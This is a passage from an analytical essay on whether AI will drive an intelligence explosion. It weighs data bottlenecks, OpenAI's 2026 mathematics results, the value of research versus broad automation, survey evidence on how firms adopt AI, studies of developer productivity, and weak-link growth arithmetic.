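Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that arguments like Reed's are based on confusing a trained model with the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games with the same algorithm. The Transformer was designed to process text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Humans evolved their ability to learn as hunters on the savanna, and can use it to learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore need to invent a method that learns jobs as quickly as people do, rather than master every job inside the data centre.

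Forethought suggests they could develop such a method on programming and mathematics, then test it on unrelated digital tasks, such as a computer game, accounting software or a badly designed government IT system. If the method worked on all of these, it would probably work on other tasks too. To teach the AI a job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, producing more than 300 years of recorded experience.

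This answers Reed's claim that better learning cannot help. Missing data can be collected, at least for jobs that people already do, so it is not a permanent obstacle. However, the examples support this less than they seem to. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, and each game took almost no time or money and had a clear result. Most jobs offer neither easy practice nor clear results. Human learning is a better precedent, but people learn their jobs by doing them, with customers and colleagues to correct them.

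The recordings would also leave out slow results. If it takes a year to learn whether a supply contract was good, four months of recordings would show many negotiations but almost no outcomes, however many cameras were used. The AI could copy what negotiators do, but it would have little basis for doing better. An efficient learner would therefore need much less deployment than Reed expects, but it would still need some for this kind of work.

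Forethought agrees with sceptics that skills learned through reinforcement learning still transfer poorly, and that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. It also describes a "paradigm tax". Today's models can work with the Transformer because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so AI may be worse at research with the replacement than with the Transformer. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because every new method would start with the same disadvantage. It would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the time an explosion takes.

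These are forecasts about learning methods that nobody has built. Forethought is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human learning, and puts much of its hope in models that learn within a single long task.

### What the mathematics shows

The mathematical results of 2026 are the strongest challenge to doubts that AI's gains will spread. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once, at a cost of millions of dollars, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). On 6 October, the company released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 problems. The average result took only as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put very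 roughly at $100 to $1,000.

OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, and special cases of another 27 percent. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which is about where a certain function equals zero and has consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the function has no zeros to the right of a line at 1/2. The manuscript rules out zeros to the right of 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians had never before excluded a whole strip of this kind.

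The range of the results suggests that AI can advance without developers having to fix each failure separately. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI trained the model in each field, but it can evidently transfer ideas between distant parts of mathematics.

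Reed's argument can accommodate this, because a proof, like a program, is text. Mathematicians have left centuries of proofs as well as descriptions of them. Proofs are also unusually easy to check. About 42 percent of the results come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three other proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. If most of the proofs without a Lean version are correct, the model's ability extends beyond what a machine has checked. But given time, experts can still agree on whether a proof is right, which they may never do about whether a company chose the right strategy.

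A low success rate is also acceptable in mathematics. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the 372 published results amount to 9 percent of them. The true success rate may be higher, since the company published only results it considered significant. A 10 percent success rate would be outstanding for a mathematician working on famous problems but useless for a payroll clerk preparing payslips. AI research is like mathematics here, because a laboratory can try a hundred ideas, discard 95 and still benefit from the rest.

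The results look weaker on the parts of the mathematicians' work that were harder to check. People had posed the problems, so the release does not show whether AI can choose worthwhile questions. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, but a person must confirm that this is the statement mathematicians care about, and nobody had done so when Leech and colleagues wrote. The manuscripts are also hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior colleague of the writer says one of the October papers would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

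The same model produced superb proofs but poor explanations, as we would expect if AI were improving faster in only some abilities. The poor explanations are only weak evidence that AI cannot explain well, because OpenAI may have made little effort to get readable papers.

Practical uses are uncertain too. One result is a new method for multiplying large tables of numbers, which makes up most of the computation inside AI models. Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the number of steps by eight with the method taught in school, but by only 4.8 with the new method once the tables are large enough. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, according to comments collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026).

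### How much is research worth?

Even an AI that excelled at all research might not be the most valuable kind. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that ordinary work matters more to growth than research does. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. According to official estimates, research and development by private firms contributed 0.2 percentage points of this. Erdil and Barnett add another 0.2 points for public research, which brings the total to about a fifth of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, buildings and other capital, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

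They also find that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research does.

The one-fifth figure probably understates research's contribution, because better technology is one reason firms buy more equipment. When this extra capital is included, the textbook growth model with a labour elasticity of 0.6 implies that each point of total factor productivity growth eventually raises output per worker by 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.7 points. Research would then explain about 0.7 of the 1.9 points, more than a third. Learning from other firms also has little value unless someone has first made a discovery.

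Erdil and Barnett anticipate the objection that the data miss benefits that spill over to other firms. They reply that even if research drove all growth in total factor productivity, the estimates of Bloom and his co-authors would imply an elasticity of 0.3, half that of labour. But this comparison assumes AI would multiply research and ordinary labour by the same factor. The table uses their elasticities and assumes they stay constant over very large changes, which is doubtful.

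| What AI multiplies | Elasticity | Output becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All labour, 10 times | 0.6 | 4 times as large |
| Research, 10 times | 0.12 | 1.3 times |
| Research, 10 times | 0.3 | 2 times |
| Research, 100 times | 0.3 | 4 times |

Automating ordinary work would matter far more than automating research if AI could do both equally well. But research could matter as much if AI multiplies it a hundredfold before it can do much else. The case for broad automation therefore depends on timing. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six, while the others involve handling samples, using equipment or coordinating studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of that, it will already have automated many more routine jobs.

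This is persuasive for medicine and less so for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives reasons to expect AI research to be an early exception: researchers' salaries are high, regulation is light, mistakes do little harm, and AI companies know the work and own records of it. It adds that governments may put military and technological advantage ahead of consumer welfare.

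Growth figures also miss some of the value of research. A commenter on the same post objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than it added to output. In an online discussion of the article, Barnett has since narrowed his claim to say that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating labour broadly. He explains that technological progress depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour as well as formal research, and that he does not think it is less important than other kinds of value.

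### What a laboratory would train for

Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI companies would earn more from systems that browse the web and operate office software than from systems that do Nobel-level research. A company that does research keeps only part of the benefit, because others copy or build on its discoveries, while an employer will pay directly for work it needs done.

AI research is an unusual case because the laboratory is its own customer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's training, research and internal use of its models took computing power worth about $12 billion a year. Getting 10 percent more out of that computing power would save about $1.2 billion a year. Selling 10 percent more to customers would bring in about $4.5 billion a year, based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the 66 cents it kept of each dollar earlier in the year. By this rough measure, Anthropic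 would gain nearly four times as much from selling more AI for ordinary work.

But the comparison leaves out future sales. Faster research leads to better models, which sell more, and a laboratory that falls behind its rivals may lose most of its existing sales. The more a company believes in a feedback loop, the more reason it has to train models for AI research at the expense of this year's revenue. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) point out that AI progress could then speed up before most of the world noticed.

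So far, laboratories have rarely had to choose between speeding up AI research and making AI useful elsewhere, because programming serves both purposes. Altman has written that perhaps nothing is as significant as using AI for faster AI research, and Reed thinks the whole industry has converged on coding and AI research. Yet OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. This suggests that the company doubts automated researchers will soon make such lessons unnecessary, or that it wants to sell to banks now.

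Some of the spending directly serves neither research nor customers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes mathematics as an unusual form of marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says it had its model work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Even if the effort cost the $15 million that Information Age mentions, that would be only 0.03 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, too small a share to reveal much about the company's priorities.

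If Reed is right, laboratories also have a research motive to sell ordinary products, because customers supply the practice that their models lack. Learning from customers' use already causes disputes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had used OpenAI's programming agent in his work on fluid equations, asked whether the company had trained its model on his sessions. OpenAI denied using any specific user's data to solve the problem, but could not rule out that de-identified data from his use of its products had helped improve its models.

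Business customers are more guarded with their data. Forethought says the most successful sales pitch to companies today is a promise never to train on it, since what a model learns from one company could help that company's competitors. A laboratory can therefore deploy its AI in thousands of firms and learn little from them. Forethought expects this to change once the data is valuable enough. A laboratory could pay firms for their data with its own shares, or train a separate model for each firm that only that firm may use. A separate model protects the firm's secrets, but the laboratory then has to teach its AI the same job again at the next company.

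## How quickly do firms put AI to work?

AI companies may learn little from the firms that use their models. Those firms may also gain little at first, because they have to find out which tasks the model can do reliably and then reorganise the rest of their work around it. Broad AI capabilities could soon raise economic output if this takes months, but if it takes decades, the third link in the singularity narrative fails because of the delay, however good the models become.

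### Four stages

The best-known argument that firms will take decades to put AI to work is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but gradually. They accept that AI methods could improve suddenly, but argue that a better method has to pass through three more stages before it raises output, each with its own speed limit. The examples and measures in the table come mostly from slides Narayanan prepared for a World Bank conference.

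| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How to measure progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Language models | Scarce computing power, researchers crowding around the same ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Unreliability, know-how that firms have never written down | Trials with professionals |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn and change habits | Surveys |
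| Diffusion | Software personalised for every user | Reorganisation, regulation and law | Economic statistics |

The stages also feed back into each other, because many products improve only through use. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, concludes that each round of AI progress must wait until firms have widely deployed the AI from the previous round. Reed makes much the same argument about training data, and the same reply applies, because an AI that learned from fewer examples would need less deployment.

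Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. A more complex system, made by the hospital software company Epic, was supposed to detect sepsis. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

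*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), replies that this argument considers only the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. A hospital has to buy, install and approve a sepsis detector, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures are from around 2024, so it is very unlikely that both describe the typical doctor.

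Even the higher figure would not settle the question. Doctors can check a treatment plan with a chatbot without changing anything else about the hospital, so the practice spreads easily, but for the same reason it may improve care without letting the hospital treat many more patients.

### Factories and cars

Electrification is the classic case of a technology whose benefits came slowly. As Narayanan and Kapoor paraphrase the economic historian Paul David, electric motors were widespread but didn't show up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882.

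A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts that drove the machines through belts. Every machine had to stand where a shaft could reach it. Many owners who electrified replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order the product moved through the factory. That required new buildings, different training and more independent workers, and firms had to experiment to find out what worked.

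This is good evidence that reorganisation matters, but weaker evidence that it must take 40 years. A sound factory building lasts for decades, and few owners would demolish one to make better use of electric motors. A company that sells insurance or software has less to demolish, although its old computer systems and contracts can also be hard to replace. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the deeper objection that earlier technologies complemented human thought, while AI imitates it. An AI might suggest a better factory layout, which an electric motor could not do.

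Self-driving cars are a more recent example. As the technology improved, companies could test it on more realistic roads, which gave them better data to improve it further. AlphaZero went through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself, but with cars it took more than two decades because no company could safely put a vastly larger fleet on the road after each improvement.

The AI Futures Project attributes the delay in driverless cars to how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, since teenagers learn to drive in months. But somebody also has to show that the car is safe. American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To be 95 percent confident that a driverless system is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 60,000 miles a year, would take 50 years to drive that far, and a fleet of 5,000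 would take one year. An AI that learned from less data would need just as many test miles, unless regulators accepted other evidence.

Self-driving cars are also evidence against the idea that aggressive users set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Waymo, the company with the most cautious reputation, became the leader. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and shut down, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. The AI Futures Project offers Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, as a counterexample. After an update in 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler", and millions of people kept using it. Recklessness seems to hurt a company most when its mistakes can kill somebody, and in that respect most office work is more like running a chatbot than driving a car.

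### A dip before the gain

Reorganisation costs money before it brings any in, which can make a useful technology look useless. Suppose a firm of 100 people sells $20 million of services a year. For one year it moves five of them from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI. Sales fall to $19 million while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 5 percent. The five have produced a better way of working, but national statistics mostly do not count that as output.

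Once the five return to their old jobs, the new methods raise everyone's output by 10 percent and sales reach $22 million. Measured productivity rises 16 percent from its low point, though the true gain is 10 percent. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity dips and then climbs like a J.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

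The J-curve can be used to excuse disappointing statistics, because measured productivity would look flat both if firms were investing in a large future gain and if AI were not helping them much. But the amount it can hide is limited. If firms put 2 percent of their labour into uncounted reorganisation, measured productivity is about 2 percent too low. Hiding a 20 percent gain would require about a fifth of the workforce to be redesigning the work of the rest, and a change that large would have been noticed.

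### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent had, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the survey goes to about 200,000 businesses at a time and that each one answers every twelve weeks. In his averages of the latest six surveys, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49.

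Half of American firms will use AI in about three years if the share using it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in less than two years if it keeps rising by the same percentage. Either would be fast compared with factory electrification, at least for simple use.

Comparisons with earlier years need care because in November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions". The measured rate rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) argues that the old wording missed most of what firms do with AI. In Europe, where surveys ask about specific purposes, only 21 percent of firms that use AI use it in production, while 35 percent use it in marketing and sales. The old wording accounts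 for much of the slow diffusion that several early papers inferred from the low American figures.

The new figure may still be too low. The St. Louis Fed estimated that if the two kinds of use were related in the United States as they are in Europe, about 34 percent of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025. European surveys give firms a list of eight technologies, which probably reminds them of uses they would otherwise forget. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), also from the St. Louis Fed, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product by September 2026. But that figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a corporate-card company, who may be quicker than most firms to buy new software.

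Workers seem to have adopted AI ahead of their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of people used generative AI for work, while only about 18 percent of firms used any AI. Part of the gap arises because large firms use AI more and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a special edition of the Census survey, finds that firms using AI accounted for 32 percent of employment. Even if all their employees used it, another 9 percent of all workers would have to be using it at employers that report no AI use. If only half did, the figure would be 25 percent.

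The St. Louis Fed attributes the mismatch mostly to measurement, and differences between the surveys must explain some of it. But the numbers also fit the AI Futures Project's claim that people adopt AI without waiting for institutions. A firm is very unlikely to have reorganised around chatbots that its employees use on their own initiative.

### Shallow use

A firm's output depends more on how it uses AI than on whether it uses it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through the bank's training programme. In August 2026, 86 percent used AI, up from 56 percent in 2024, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners are unlikely to be typical, since they chose to take a business course, but that makes the low rate of integration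 more striking. Their use is becoming more serious, though, as the share of users who apply AI to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 percent in two years.

The broadest evidence on results comes from an older survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of their firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

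The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which may explain the reports of "no effect". Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI assisted between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of American work hours in 2024 and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent, which implies that an hour of work with AI is worth about 25 percent more than an hour without it. If everyone at a firm used AI as much as its executives do, for nearly 4 percent of a 40-hour week, productivity would rise by about 0.9 percent. An executive could easily miss a gain of that size among the usual ups and downs of a business, so "no effect" in such a survey probably means no effect large enough to notice.

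Over the next three years, the same executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. The productivity gain would add nearly half a percentage point a year to the usual 2 percent growth. Reaching the 4 to 5 percent growth that Moll and Imas consider reasonable would take a boost roughly four to six times as large. If these firms were deep in the dip of a large J-curve, we would expect their executives to forecast larger gains.

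Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI quite well. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that the actual rate at the end of June was in line with that. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of firms expected in the winter and spring to be using AI within six months, and that the rate was slightly higher by early autumn. Executives may still be bad at forecasting what AI will achieve, which is harder to predict than whether they will buy it.

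The survey's timing is a better reason for doubt. The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so they were looking back on three years when AI tools were mostly chatbots. Firms have since spent far more on agents that write software. It makes sense to look at programmers to see what happens when people use more capable tools heavily.

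### A company that told its programmers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues review before merging it into the main version. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

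The company approached its target in the tenth month. The announcement alone had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, kept growing with practice, and doubled only after about nine months of use. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase. Pull requests became larger and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

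He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted any general trend using coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. With the strictest controls for the calendar month, the estimated effect was 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

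Two details of the study resemble electrification. The gains were concentrated in *repositories* (separate bodies of code) created since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones, much as electric motors achieved little in buildings designed for steam. The extra output also moved the pressure to code review, where each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

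But within months of the announcement, automated review at the company covered more pull requests than human review did. Developers undid changes and had to fix them later at the same rates as before, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered, although some kinds of damage to a large program take years to appear.

This is the best evidence that a firm can reorganise around AI quickly, but it comes from a nearly ideal case: a software company that sells AI features itself, put no limit on its engineers' use of the tools and had a boss demanding results. He and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound. Even if an ordinary company took five times as long, it would need about four years. The study cannot show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

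### Where the extra code goes

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers closer to the point where it reaches customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang combined public activity on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which tools. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. They also tested the method on coding tools without AI and found no spurious effects.

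The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a finished version for users.

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
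| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the drop comes at the first step, between lines of code and commits. The drop there mainly shows that AI writes a lot of code for each piece of work, which is another reason to discount the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic. It is only weak evidence of obstacles inside firms.

Pull requests increase almost as much as commits, so developers seem to complete most of the additional work they start. The number of projects rises by only half, which suggests that much of the effort goes into programs they were already working on. That isn't necessarily wasteful, because a new feature may be more useful in an existing program with many users than in a program with none.

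The 30 percent rise in releases is the figure most relevant to economic output. Before releasing a program, people have to test it, decide that it is ready and prepare to support its users. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next, so extra code soon adds little unless the human stages speed up too. But counting releases understates the gain if each one now contains more. In a study by He and colleagues, pull requests had grown larger, and the same may be true of releases.

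The final loss occurs after release. Demirer and colleagues studied the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a software download site. The number of new apps released rose overall from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not increase in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. People also have limited time to spend on apps. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in law, where both sides can use AI to produce more documents without improving the outcome for society.

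We can't learn much from app stores or public code about the software that companies write for their own use or sell to other companies. A study by He and colleagues found that merged changes doubled at one such company. That is compatible with the findings of Demirer and colleagues, who identify the queue for review as one of the bottlenecks. A determined company can clear that queue, but it still has to find something worth building and people who want it.

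### Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies?

Generative AI has gained users faster than the personal computer did. About 40 percent of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 percent in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost thousands of dollars and its owner used it for hours, while many people try a free chatbot and rarely return. They think adoption of generative AI may even have been slower than that of the PC when measured in hours of use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day.

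They also dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because it then took another year to reach 200 million. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI claims more than a billion weekly users. *AI is not normal technology* adds that social media and smartphones are fairer comparisons than the PC, and that they took years to spread, not decades. But AI reaches people through phones and internet connections they already have, which explains some of its speed.

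The AI Futures Project suggests measuring AI adoption by what people will pay for it. By this measure AI is spreading unusually fast, and the ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's existing customers suggests that current users are using it more as new ones join. Surveys of firms miss the increase in use per firm almost completely, because they count a company as one AI user whether it spends $100,000 or $10 million. But a few very large accounts supply much of the spending, so it can grow rapidly even if most firms see only slight effects.

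### Can an agent install itself?

A more capable AI might be easier to adopt. The AI Futures Project argues that language models are so general, and people use them so much like a human assistant, that fitting one into a job is almost trivial. An agent could also help with its own adoption by reading a firm's old code, connecting its databases and writing instructions for its staff. This could shorten the kind of delay that slowed electrification, when people had to redesign factories around electric motors.

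The study by He and colleagues gives this argument some support. AI produced a gain of 12 percent as soon as a developer began using it, without any reorganisation, and it later took over much of the reviewing that its own output had made necessary. But most of the total gain depended on months of human practice. The study does not show that better models made the learning faster, because it covers the release of three leading models whose effects He and colleagues could not separate, and their records do not show which model a developer was using. OpenAI also sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere put its models to use, which suggests that the models cannot yet do this work themselves.

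Institutions can also cause delays, even where skill is not lacking. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising, and Narayanan and Kapoor blame institutions that are hard to reform. An AI agent might write the new software in a week, but permission to use it could take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that earlier waves of technology have already sped up the parts of a job that computers handle well, so AI often speeds up work that was not causing the delay. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

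### Replacing firms instead of changing them

AI may spread through the economy even if slow firms don't change, because faster firms can take their customers. A new company has no old code, no staff trained in other methods and no workplace laid out for older technology. Yotzov and colleagues find that younger firms use AI more, and the contrast between old and new code repositories suggests that they would also gain more from it. The AI Futures Project's point about aggressive users is most persuasive here, because in a competitive market a few fast adopters can gain at other firms' expense.

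So far there is little evidence of this on a large scale. Many more new apps have appeared, but total app use has not risen. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a separate survey of executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) find some movement of workers between firms, but little sign that AI will soon reduce total employment. Larger companies expect to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expect modest increases. This is roughly what we would expect if smaller firms were starting to gain ground, but it could equally be because large firms have more routine office work to automate.

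New firms also take time to displace old ones. Suppose new firms built around AI have 1 percent of a market that is not growing. They will need almost ten years to take half of it if their sales rise by 50 percent a year, and between five and six years if their sales double every year. That is much faster than electrification, but too slow to transform the economy within two or three years of a breakthrough.

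In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, not ordinary firms. Laboratories can use their own models to speed up AI research even if AI spreads slowly elsewhere. But laboratories employ a tiny fraction of the workforce, so unless their AI affects the world by some route other than sales, economic output can grow only as fast as everybody else finds uses for that AI.

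## Why might output grow slowly even if AI can do most tasks?

Even if every firm used AI tomorrow, output might not rise much, because the tasks AI cannot do would still take as long as before. A builder who gets drawings, accounts and legal advice for free still needs somebody to lay the bricks. Economists who take AI seriously but doubt a near-term singularity rely heavily on this weak-link argument.

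In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. Although a computer can invert a matrix in an instant, a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. Jones nevertheless thinks AI is likely to be the most transformative technology of the modern era and could well speed up growth.

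### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones had worked out much of the mathematics with two colleagues by 2017. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat all production as a list of tasks, each of which either people or machines carry out. Output depends on every task, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ, is below one. Doing more of one task therefore only partly makes up for a shortage of another. If all tasks are equally important, the formula is

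output = [average of (task output)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

With σ = 0.5 both exponents equal −1, which leaves

output = 1 ÷ average of (1 ÷ task output).

Average speed works the same way. A trip of 100 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour takes two hours. If the car covered the first half of the distance instantly, the trip would still take one hour, so the average speed would only double.

Suppose that total output is 1 divided by the average of 1 ÷ output across all tasks. If every task starts with an output of 1, total output is also 1. AI then makes half of the tasks free and unlimited. Those tasks now add zero to the average and the other half add 0.5, so total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. If workers from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets twice as many workers and produces twice as much, so total output rises to 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. When AI takes over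 90 percent of tasks, the limit is 10 if those workers don't move to the remaining tasks and 100 if they do.

| Tasks that become free | Displaced workers | Output at most | Growth if it takes 15 years | Growth if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stay idle | 2 times | 4.7% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 50% | Move to remaining tasks | 4 times | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| 90% | Stay idle | 10 times | 16.6% | 8.0% |
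| 90% | Move to remaining tasks | 100 times | 36% | 16.6% |

These rates count only AI's contribution, and any other growth would add to them. A fourfold gain within 15 years would look like the double-digit growth that many people in the AI industry forecast, while the same gain over 30 years would look like an unusually strong period for an ordinary economy. In the last row, growth passes the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth even though people still do a tenth of the tasks. So weak links limit output, but growth stays modest only if the limit is low or the economy takes a long time to reach it.

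The example assumes that all tasks matter equally, that automated tasks cost nothing, that the remaining tasks need only labour, and that workers never become more productive at them. It also assumes that displaced workers do their new jobs as well as anyone. Some of these assumptions make the limits too high, because AI needs chips and electricity, and a redundant accountant cannot immediately start work as a nurse. Others make the limits too low, because AI might help nurses work faster without replacing them, and people may invent new products.

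The result is very sensitive to σ. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3, which lowers the fourfold limit to 2.7 and the hundredfold limit to 27. With σ at 0.75, the same limits would be 16 and 10,000. With σ at one or above, making even a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti regard that as a good reason to think the true value is below one.

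They also cite studies, most of which put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures include the option of handing a whole task to a machine, so substitution between tasks should be harder still. But the studies measure how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and the cost of equipment, and nobody knows whether these estimates would hold if half the tasks in an economy became free.

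### Spending moves to what stays expensive

The economist William Baumol noticed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming and manufacturing have shrunk in this way, while many services with slow productivity growth have taken up a growing share of people's spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

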